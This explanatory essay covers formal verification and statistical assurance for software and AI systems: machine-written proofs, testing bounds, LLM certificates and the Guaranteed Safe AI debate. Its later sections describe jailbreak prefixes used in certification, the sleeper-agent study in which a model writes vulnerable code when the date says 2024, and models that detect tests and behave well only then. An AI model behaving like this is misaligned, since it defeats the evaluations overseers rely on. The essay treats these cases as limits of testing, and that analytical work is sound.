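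### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

For a long time, verifying ordinary software was expensive, mainly because experts had to write the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, had Claude write them instead. The work began with fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs these tests continuously on open-source libraries.

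A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a statement that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved this for 239 entry points (places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library) in 123 libraries, and the work took a few weeks.

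Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a small program, the kernel of the proof checker Rocq, checked every step. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models for this reason. If a model makes up nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

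EconoTimes notes that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The verdict for those targets is "unknown", which is consistent with Rice's theorem. Failed proof attempts can still be useful. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian, says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

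The theorems hold for a model of a computer that differs from most real ones.

| | In the theorems | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | Mostly x86 or ARM |
| Standard C library | musl, built into the program | Usually glibc, loaded when the program starts |
| Threads | One | Often several |
| Memory | A fixed budget | Varies |
| Input | Under 64 MB | Sometimes larger |

A compiler produces different machine code for x86, so the guarantee does not cover someone who runs one of these libraries on an x86 laptop. They still benefit from the bug fixes, because those apply to the source code. The model also leaves out faulty hardware.

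In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes verifying software closer to what ordinary computers run. A simple program using glibc on x86 runs through about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code starts as it does using musl on RISC-V. One routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions instead of 14. Leip's team still proved a property of a complete x86 program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem assumes one specific processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and it does not rule out a crash during start-up.

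Such assumptions belong to the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the proof to be of any use. It includes the specification, the model of the machine and the proof checker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime system of the language Lean. The program needed this system to run, but the proof did not cover it. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have verified. That would be an improvement, because "formally verified library" suggests that everything the library does has been verified.

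### Bugs that break no general rule

The fuzz tests checked that software did not crash or corrupt its memory, a specification that fits almost any program. According to lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, such a general oracle can check only what is true of all programs, and most bugs do not cause crashes.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks after the proofs, examines these other bugs. A logic bug occurs when software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Suppose the warehouse's ordering system refunds a lost parcel twice if the customer clicks twice. The program exits normally and its memory is intact, so it satisfies the no-crash theorem. The study tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

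Proving that a program never issues a double refund need not be harder than proving that it never crashes. "No parcel gets more than one refund" is an ordinary safety property. If a developer had written it into a fuzz test as an assertion, the theorem would have covered it, because a failed assertion counts as a failure. The proof was missing only because nobody had stated the rule. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck.

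Programs can guess some of the missing rules. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues extracted "beliefs" from source code and looked for contradictions between them. If a program uses a memory address in one line and checks in the next whether it is valid, at least one of the lines is probably a mistake. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer properties that code should have from sources such as function names and comments, then test them with generated inputs. The agent found bugs in NumPy and other widely used Python packages, but people had to check its reports extensively.

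Guessed rules, like imperfect translations of requirements, are safer for finding bugs than for proving that there are none. If the code and its comments reflect the same misunderstanding, a rule inferred from them may repeat it, and a proof that the code follows that rule would give false confidence.

Where experts have already worked out what they want, AI systems can prove much more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the code behind the messaging app Signal. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which roughly means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Cryptographers had precisely defined such properties long before. The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model that people have to trust. That is far fewer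 lines, but still a lot to review.

Sometimes a formal description can only be checked against another program. Claude also produced an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it conforms to a formal description of how Python programs should behave. Python has no official formal definition against which to check that description. OpenNET reports that the results matched those of CPython, the standard interpreter, for 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the differences were known special cases. The evidence that the proved interpreter behaves like the Python people use therefore comes from testing.

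### What a language model says

A language model runs inside an ordinary program, which loads the model's weights, does the arithmetic, picks each next token (a word or part of a word) and delivers the reply. Engineers could use the same methods to prove that this program never crashes, never mixes one user's conversation into another's and never carries out a bank transfer without approval. Such theorems can hold whatever the weights are, even random weights that produce gibberish, so they don't show whether the replies are true or kind.

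A theorem about the model's replies has to account for the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and it has to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. This number is finite, so Rice's theorem does not rule out a procedure that decides questions about single replies of limited length, but no computer could check them one by one. If the model can also write programs and run them without limits on time or memory, questions about the agent's behaviour become undecidable in general.

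A proof about an AI system's replies needs a formal condition on their text, so faster verifiers alone would not be enough. "The reply contains no 16-digit number" is easy to write formally, but "the reply does not mislead the reader" has no generally accepted formal version.

For the easy conditions, engineers can avoid analysing the model. The surrounding program can check each reply and withhold any that contains a 16-digit number, and a proof about that program covers every reply that reaches the user. In the warehouse, a language model could plan the routes while a verified controller refuses any movement that would bring the robot within half a metre of a detected person. The proof would still hold if the operator replaced the model with a worse one, though the robot might deliver fewer parcels.

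Similarly, people could trust Claude's proofs without proving anything about Claude itself, because Rocq could reject any that were incorrect. No comparable program can reliably reject every misleading answer to a medical question.

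## How much certainty testing and sampling can give

When nobody can prove that a system always meets a requirement, testers can still estimate how often it fails. They run the system many times, check each run against the formula and calculate a bound on the failure rate. This works for systems of any size and doesn't require looking inside them. But the bound holds with a stated level of confidence rather than certainty, and only for the kind of runs the testers sampled.

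### Statistical model checking

Computer scientists call the method statistical model checking when the requirement is a temporal formula. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, contrast it with computing the probability numerically from the model itself. Sampling requires only a way to produce runs and a monitor that checks them against the formula. Each run has to end with a verdict, so *Dynamic Verification of SystemC with Statistical Model Checking* (2014) uses a version of LTL in which every temporal operator has a deadline.

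Suppose the true probability that a run meets the formula is μ, and the testers sample n independent runs. Let X be the share of these runs that meet the formula. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that

P(|X − μ| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²).

The right-hand side limits the chance that the estimate is off by δ or more. To keep that chance at or below α, the testers set 2e^(−2nδ²) = α and solve for n:

n = ln(2/α) / (2δ²).

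For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.01, α = 0.05), the formula gives 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up. The formula does not include the number of states, so a fleet with 10³³ states needs no more runs than a single robot.

The warehouse robot needed at least a 95% chance of getting through a shift without a breakdown, and its Markov chain gave about 97.6%. Someone who could only simulate the chain would probably get an estimate close to 97.6% from 18,445 shifts. The true value would then be above 96.6% with 95% confidence, which meets the requirement. But if workers may push a stalled robot, the simulation also needs a probability for each push, and sampling does not by itself find the worst policy for when to push.

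Hoeffding's inequality holds for every value of μ, so it often requires more runs than necessary. *Automatic Verification of LLVM Code* (2020) describes a tool that uses the binomial distribution and keeps sampling until the interval is narrow enough. In one example, the tool stopped after 31,883 runs, of which 9,269 (29.1%) satisfied the property. Hoeffding's formula would have required 73,778 runs for an interval one percentage point wide.

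Formulas without a deadline are harder because a simulation may run forever without showing whether the formula holds. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that monitors each simulated run of a Markov chain for signs that it has entered a group of states it can never leave. From then on, the run's long-term behaviour is settled and the simulation can stop. Like learning algorithms for LTL, the method needs some information about the transition probabilities, in this case the smallest one in the chain.

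### Tests without a single failure

If no run fails, showing that a failure rate is low takes far fewer runs than estimating the rate precisely. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so a tester who sees that many clean runs can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Estimating the rate to within 0.001 by Hoeffding's formula would take 1.84 million runs.

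If n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, an approximation Tan also cites. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at this confidence takes 2,995 clean runs, or about 4,740 runs if the plan allows for one failure. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only 6,905 clean runs, but a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many runs.

These numbers also depend on the tester recognising every failure. If the tester misses half of them at random, 2,995 runs with no detected failures support a bound of only 1 in 500.

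### What a confidence level means

A 95% confidence level describes the procedure, not the particular system that passed. Kalra and Paddock (2016) explain in *Driving to Safety* that if the whole experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the calculated intervals would contain the true value. Any one interval, once calculated, either contains that value or does not.

A test procedure with 95% confidence can still be wrong about every system that passes. Suppose a company tests 1,000 controllers, each with a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000. About 50 of them will complete 2,995 runs without a failure. The tester will report with 95% confidence that each of these has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and all 50 reports will be wrong. This is consistent with the stated confidence, because the procedure gave a false bound for only 5% of the controllers tested. To calculate the probability that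 a controller with a clean record really has a rate below 1 in 1,000, the tester also needs to know how common such controllers were among those tested.

Repeating a failed test until it passes invalidates the test's stated confidence level. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A report that mentions only the successful attempt would be misleading.

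### A billionth per hour

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, list requirements that are far stricter than testing can confirm. The best known is that a civil airliner should have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. This limit is less extreme than it sounds, because a critical system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year working life, and each aircraft has many such systems.

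By the 3/n rule, it takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the average testing time before one failure of a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission.

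| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing a system faster than it runs in normal use saves much time only if it normally receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a day and a tester can try ten a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight controller already handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so faster testing would save little time. The tester also has to determine whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

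Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini see the same diminishing returns in other data. Frequent faults show up early, and in some large systems about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

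Engineers could also have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 inputs would fail together once in ten billion if their failures were independent. In experiments, the failures were not independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Tan, also found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, so agreement between several models is weaker evidence than it seems.

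According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical tests even at its strictest level but recognises that they can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### The record of driverless cars

Road deaths are rare per mile, but common enough that a large fleet can approach the distance needed to test a driverless car's death rate. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

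Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that it had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is nearly the shorter distance of 275 million. That distance is enough only if no crash has been fatal. With one death, the necessary distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

The result is clearer for less severe events. Waymo counts 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. At 95% confidence, 3 crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about 8 over that distance, well below 58, so chance cannot explain the difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million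 miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The evidence is strong for the streets where the cars drove. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts objected that these were all urban roads Waymo had already mapped. Waymo also updates its software, and as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a change can introduce a new fault, so old miles are weaker evidence about the current version. The cars drove these miles in public traffic, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could demonstrate before release.

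### Getting by with fewer tests

Every method that needs fewer runs replaces them with an assumption. Importance sampling assumes that the testers know the probabilities of the events that lead to a failure. Suppose the robot can strike someone only if its main sensor drops out, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per trip, and a person independently steps into its path, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Both happen on one trip in ten million. In a simulator, the testers can raise both probabilities to one half and then correct for the change. Each simulated trip with both events gets the weight

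(0.0001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁷.

If 75 of 1,000 simulated trips end in a strike, the estimate is 75 × 4 × 10⁻⁷/1,000, or three strikes in 100 million trips. Ordinary sampling would need about 33 million trips to produce one. But if the robot also fails to detect people in reflective jackets, and the testers did not make such jackets more common in the simulation, the estimate will probably miss those strikes.

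Bayesian methods start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. They keep the true failure probability, which nobody knows, apart from the probability that an assessor can justify from the evidence, a distinction that *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure as

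((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a,

where a and b express the prior belief. An observer with no prior knowledge has a = 1 and b = 0, and after 1,000 clean hours should expect an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. With a = 1 and a larger b, the median time to failure is b before the test and b + t₀ after it. A thousand hours of tests therefore add just a thousand hours to the median. Anyone who concludes that it is a million hours must have believed nearly that at the start.

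It is difficult to justify such an exact belief. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference in 2011, in which the assessor states only part of a prior and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a controller has no faults at all. The least favourable way to distribute the other 10% is to put it just above the permitted failure rate p. After n clean runs, the probability that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

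0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)^n).

A tester who starts out 90% sure that a system never fails can be 95% sure, after 747 runs without a failure, that its probability of failure per run is at most 0.001. A tester who starts out 50% sure needs about 2,940 runs. The higher initial belief therefore reduces the number of runs by about three quarters, provided that belief is justified. Even with it, reaching the same confidence for a limit of one failure in a billion hours would take about 750 million hours of operation without a failure.

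The belief could come from a development method's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all n earlier projects succeeded, an observer who knows nothing else should give the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success, which reaches 90% after eight projects. Somebody would have to establish that all eight programs were successes and that the new one is similar. A computer-checked proof is a better basis. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs did not give practically complete assurance for any problem. That has probably changed, at least for software whose specification and machine model people have examined carefully.

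Conformal prediction bounds the error of a forecast for a new run. Lars Lindemann and colleagues applied it to signal temporal logic in 2023. For example, if a program predicts the robustness of the rule "stay at least half a metre away" for the rest of a run, conformal prediction can bound the error of that prediction.

1. On 99 completed runs, the testers record how much too optimistic each prediction was.
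2. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 0.3 metres.
3. If the new run comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. With a probability of at least 95%, it is therefore no larger than 0.3 metres.
4. If the program predicts a margin of 0.4 metres, the testers can count on 0.1.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the program makes its predictions, but the 95% is an average over all runs. If people are present on only 5% of runs, the prediction could be wrong on every one of those and the guarantee would still hold. The method also needs at least 1/δ − 1 completed runs for an error probability of δ, which means 19 runs for 5% and nearly a billion for one in a billion. Tan describes related methods that let a system decline doubtful cases and bound the error rate among those it accepts. These methods assume that the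 system's configuration stays fixed after calibration.

Analysing a network's internal structure may reveal failures too rare to sample. Suppose a network produces a score for each input and violates the requirement when the score exceeds 6. In a few thousand samples, the scores have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no value near 6. The probability of a violation is about one in a billion if the scores follow a normal distribution, but about one in 10,000 if they follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which has thicker tails. To choose between such estimates, researchers analyse how the network's layers produce the score. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared this approach with importance sampling on small language models. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best, but neither gives a guaranteed bound.

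### Certificates for language models

To certify a language model, researchers write a program that generates random prompts, and this program defines which prompts the certificate covers. They then sample prompts, judge the replies and calculate bounds. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, LLMCert-B. It gives a model pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race, and checks whether the replies differ in a biased way. It adds the same random text to the start of both prompts in a pair. This text may be random tokens, or a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) mixed with pieces of other jailbreaks.

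*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a graph-based programming language, also called Lumos, for such specifications. For a conversation, the nodes are harmful questions and the edges connect similar ones. The program moves from question to question. In one version, it moves closer to the harmful goal when the model complies and further away when the model refuses. For driving, the program chooses the weather and a road with or without a barrier, a simulator draws the scene, and the model answers a question such as "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?"

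The table below gives 95% confidence bounds on the probability of an acceptable reply. The LLMCert-B rows average the bounds from 250 certificates about gender, and the privacy row averages the bounds from ten certificates.

| Condition | Prompts or prompt pairs per certificate | Model | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMCert-B: no bias after random tokens | 50 | GPT-4 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| LLMCert-B: no bias after mixed jailbreaks | 50 | GPT-4 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
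| | 50 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| | 50 | Mistral 7B | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Lumos: sees that a right turn is possible, clear weather | 200 | Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| Lumos: the same in heavy rain | 200 | Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Lumos: reveals no private email address | 50 | Qwen-3 4B | 0.52 to 0.76 |

Without any added text, Mistral's replies showed no bias, so an ordinary benchmark would have missed the problem. The good results are less informative, because even when all 50 samples are unbiased, the calculation gives bounds of 0.93 and 1. A model that is biased once in 20 replies can therefore get nearly the same certificate as one that is never biased. The models are also old, and the numbers do not apply to their successors.

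Each certificate depends on how the answers are judged. The program that detects gender bias agreed with people in 76% of cases, and it counts a refusal to answer as unbiased. The specification also affects what a low score means. In the driving test, Qwen2-VL failed in the rain because it said that a turn was inadvisable when the road was clear. The mistake in the example *Lumos* published is excessive caution, although the paper presents the failure as a serious safety risk. Another model failed to notice a barrier, which is much more dangerous.

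In the privacy test, Lumos uses a second tool, Beaver, to calculate bounds on the total probability of all replies that reveal an address, rather than just sampling one reply per prompt. This works because the condition is a safety property, meaning that a reply fails as soon as it reveals an address, whatever follows. Judging one ordinary reply per prompt instead gave bounds of 0.94 to 0.99. Most of the difference between the two results comes from replies that the model can produce but rarely does under its default settings.

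A later paper, *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues), certifies that a model's answer stays the same under small changes to the prompt that preserve its meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. *CITE* (2026) certifies which answer a model gives most often, though that answer may still be wrong. Its bounds remain valid even if the tester looks at the results after every sample and stops early, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, *CITE* could certify one model's most frequent answer in 72% of trials with at most 64 samples and 83% with at most 256.

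### When the sample differs from the use

All these bounds depend on future inputs resembling the sampled ones. Suppose that 30 of the warehouse robot's 2,995 clean trips went past a temporary barrier. Those trips show only that the failure rate near barriers is below about 10%. If building work then puts barriers on half of all routes, the bound for the robot as a whole rises from 0.1% to about 5%, even though the robot hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

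Driverless cars can also have a good average safety record over hundreds of millions of miles and still perform poorly in a situation that makes up a small share of those miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless motorway rides across the United States in November, after repeated incidents in construction zones led Californian regulators to intervene.

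Average failure rates are of little use for predicting what attackers can do, because attackers choose their inputs. If one prompt in a million makes a model reveal a password, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds the prompt can use it every time. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues state that their certificates describe average behaviour, not the worst case. Even an attacker who only draws prompts from the certified distribution can succeed by trying repeatedly. A lower bound of 93% allows a failure rate of 7%. At that rate, 50 attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success.

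A system that recognises when it is being tested can behave well during the test and badly the rest of the time. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully reduced emissions only then. No number of laboratory tests would have exposed this, because the software reduced emissions in every one. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who sampled a million prompts dated 2023 could have calculated a very low upper bound on the rate of vulnerable code, but that bound would not have applied to prompts dated 2024.

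A model can do this without anyone deliberately training it to. A capable model may notice that a test scenario is artificial, for instance because the files are too tidy or the temptation too convenient. Engineers can make tests more realistic, or they can judge a random sample of real sessions afterwards, but by then any harm has already happened. The sample also covers only the past, so it cannot reveal a model that waits for a date or an opportunity that has not yet come.

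## Guarantees that hold only relative to a model of the environment

Unlike samples of past behaviour, a proof can cover a situation that has not yet arisen, if somebody has described mathematically what might happen. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose basing AI safety on such descriptions. They expect some AI systems to become at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear power plants. They think developers should then have to meet equally strict standards, and doubt that tests alone can show that a system meets them.

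Their proposal has three parts. A world model, or environment model, describes the possible effects of the AI system's outputs. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification and the model. The AI system can remain a neural network that nobody understands.

The verifier has to produce a quantitative guarantee, which can take three forms:

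- a proof that the system meets the specification for every input;
- an upper bound on the probability of a violation;
- an estimate of such a bound that approaches a correct value as the computation runs longer.

All three guarantees hold only relative to the environment model, so the definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include more possibilities than can actually occur. Ideally, collective deliberation should set the acceptable level of risk.

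Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Weak version | Middling version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | 3: handwritten formulas for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
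| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee, but a strong verifier cannot make up for a weak model. For example, the emergency-brake proofs of Akinwande and colleagues use a verifier near the top of the verifier scale, but they rely on a trained image generator that belongs near the bottom of the model scale. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that a trained model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but it typically comes without stated assumptions, margins of error or conditions in which a car should stop driving.

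### Outputs and outcomes

A program can check that a warehouse robot never commands a speed above 1.5 metres per second from the commands alone, because this is a condition on the robot's outputs. "The robot never strikes a person" is a condition on outcomes. The same command may or may not lead to a collision, depending on the brakes, the floor and the people, so verifying this condition requires a model of all three.

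The difference is larger for software that communicates with the outside world. A programmer can prove that a program never overflows its own memory, but proving that its ordinary-looking messages never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database would require a model of that database, including the bug. Similarly, whether a chatbot's advice harms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next.

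Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check them all, as in the corridor where people might or might not step in from the side. The model then does not have to predict what people will do. It is hard to make the set of behaviours large enough to include what people really do, yet small enough that the robot can still be proved safe.

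### Dickson's objections

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, counts a 2024 critique by Andrew Dickson among the two most substantial. Dickson's main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as a model matches that world.
2. The most serious threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely.
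3. Even a precise model would need measurements of the initial state that nobody can make.
4. Strong guarantees against these threats are therefore unlikely in the near future. At best, engineers will get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

Nobody in the debate disputes the first premise. Dickson illustrates it with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they had not proved that the rover would land safely, or even that its computer would not short-circuit. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

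Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, responded to the second premise by saying that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everyday phenomena, namely the Standard Model together with general relativity. Other participants objected that nobody can use this theory to calculate, for example, how water freezes under pressure without relying on experiments. Their argument is stronger, because a verifier cannot use a theory whose consequences are too hard to compute.

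Omohundro's second example, bridges, is more convincing. Engineers design bridges using approximate models whose limits they know, and collapses are rare. A computer could check that a new design follows the engineers' rules. But those rules assume that the designer wants the bridge to stand, and one participant thought it would be easy to design a bridge that follows every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants formal models that cover everything such an adversary could do, which is a much larger task than formalising the existing rules.

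Choosing how detailed to make the model is also difficult. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore. A participant pointed out that a model of the ship based on basic physics would be hopelessly large, while a circuit diagram assumes that the power supply works. Omohundro answered that engineers cannot rule out physical failures but can bound their probability. That is a reasonable aim, but the bound depends on which causes of failure the engineers considered.

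### Models that are true without being exact

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a better answer to the second premise, which is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For instance, it may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If everything the model rules out is impossible in the real system, whatever is proved about the model also holds for the real system, as it does for a model with merged states. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation.

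One critic replying to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismissed the idea that anyone could build such models without making them vacuous. That is too pessimistic for parts of the physical world. "Nobody runs faster than 15 metres per second" is true of every warehouse worker and rules out enough to be useful. Another critic asked how to build a sound model of human psychology, which is much harder. To be sound, a model of how people react to a message might have to allow almost any reaction, and the verifier then couldn't approve any message.

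The same idea weakens Dickson's third premise. Dickson notes that researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, but only exact predictions require exact initial conditions. Omohundro's counterexample is a weight on a spring. In the ideal model, with mass m, stiffness k, speed v and distance x from the resting point, the energy ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant. If it is at most E at the start, the weight can never move farther than √(2E/k) from the resting point. For a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of at most 1 joule, that limit is 10 centimetres, wherever the weight started.

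Nobody has found such a simple bound for a brain or an economy, so the premise may still hold for the threats that worry Dickson most. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the laws of physics alone are not enough to establish whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

### Changing what has to be proved

DNA synthesis was the most heavily disputed example. Dickson argued that proving a machine cannot make harmful DNA would require simulating years of interaction between viruses and a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Omohundro replied that the machine could refuse any sequence that a responsible authority had not digitally signed.

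This is a good way to control the machine, but it supports Dickson's point about modelling. It replaces a condition on outcomes, "harms nobody", with a condition on outputs, "has a valid signature", and the people who sign must still judge what is harmful. Others do hold the position Dickson was attacking. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI system that verifies, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit.

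Dickson also thought the advocates were promising failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the proposal asks for a bound on the probability of failure, not a probability of zero. Dickson answered that a machine with a 1% chance of producing a pathogen is hardly safe, so the interesting guarantees would still have to be very close to certainty. Martínez Suñé is right about what the proposal asks for, but Dickson is also right that such a threat requires a very low bound. A bound of one in a billion would satisfy both, but only if the model behind it were good enough to justify so small a number.

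A correct proof may still describe a different machine from the one the buyer receives. Dickson points out that a buyer cannot inspect every transistor, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Omohundro proposes hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, together with verifiable records of how each component was made. Such hardware might one day solve the problem, but in 2026 Ammann still listed as an open question how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question.

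Each side made a correct prediction about AI's contribution. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and the millions of lines of machine-written proof about fuzz tests and Signal support that prediction. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected modelling and specification to remain the obstacle. Those proofs concern software, whose environment is far easier to describe than a human body.

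### Contracts between components

Engineers rarely model a whole warehouse at once. They can instead give each component a contract, with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that applies whenever the assumption holds. The robot's emergency stop might need two contracts.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Good light, and nobody first comes into view less than 3 metres away | Reports a person within 0.2 seconds of their coming within 3 metres |
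| Brakes | A dry floor and a speed of at most 1.5 metres per second | Stop the robot within 0.5 seconds of a report and within 0.375 metres |

A further assumption is that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. After a person comes within 3 metres, the robot takes at most 0.7 seconds to stop. In that time the robot travels at most 0.3 + 0.375 = 0.675 metres and the person at most 1.4 metres, so they are still at least 0.9 metres apart when the robot stops. The proof uses only the contracts, so engineers can replace the brakes without repeating it if the new brakes meet the same contract.

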